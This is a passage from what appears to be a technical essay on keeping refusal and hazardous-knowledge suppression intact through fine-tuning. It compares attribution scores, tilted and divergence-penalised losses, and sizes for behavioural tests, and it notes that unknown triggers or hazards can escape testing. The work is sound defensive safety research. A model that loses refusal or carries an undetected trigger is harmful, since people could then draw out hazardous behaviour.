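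Calculating full gradients takes a lot of computation, so Ren and colleagues developed an approximation that needs only the model's predictions, internal activations and output matrix. They tested it by matching questions to their translations in other languages. In a small Qwen model, it found the right match 60 to 63% of the time. That is far above chance but not precise enough to certify that a behaviour is safe. A developer could use such scores to find risky training examples and then test the model's behaviour directly.

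A developer could also change the training loss, applying the tilted loss that Muhamed and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders to a set of refusals or obscure facts during fine-tuning. As with autoencoders, this can't help with examples that are missing from the data. Chavan and colleagues tried penalising divergence from the original model on the responses used for fine-tuning. On the finance task, the average score on other abilities was 23.6% without the penalty and 10.6% with the strongest one. The penalty covered only financial answers, so it did little to discourage changes to other abilities.

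Of these remedies, only direct behavioural tests measure the outcome. A developer would test refusal, hazardous knowledge and equally obscure harmless facts before and after both ordinary and protected fine-tuning. If knowledge of hazardous and harmless facts declined equally, the problem would be rarity. If only refusal declined, safety data would be needed to define the protected subspace. The tests have to be large enough to detect the change. With 100 requests in each test, a fall in refusal from 95% to 90% is well within chance variation, but with 1,000 it would be clear.

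Such tests can't cover a behaviour nobody has thought of or a trigger nobody knows. In such cases, protecting most directions by count is safer than protecting most of the energy, because it doesn't depend on how often a feature appeared in a particular sample. But it also preserves any unknown hazard already in the model.
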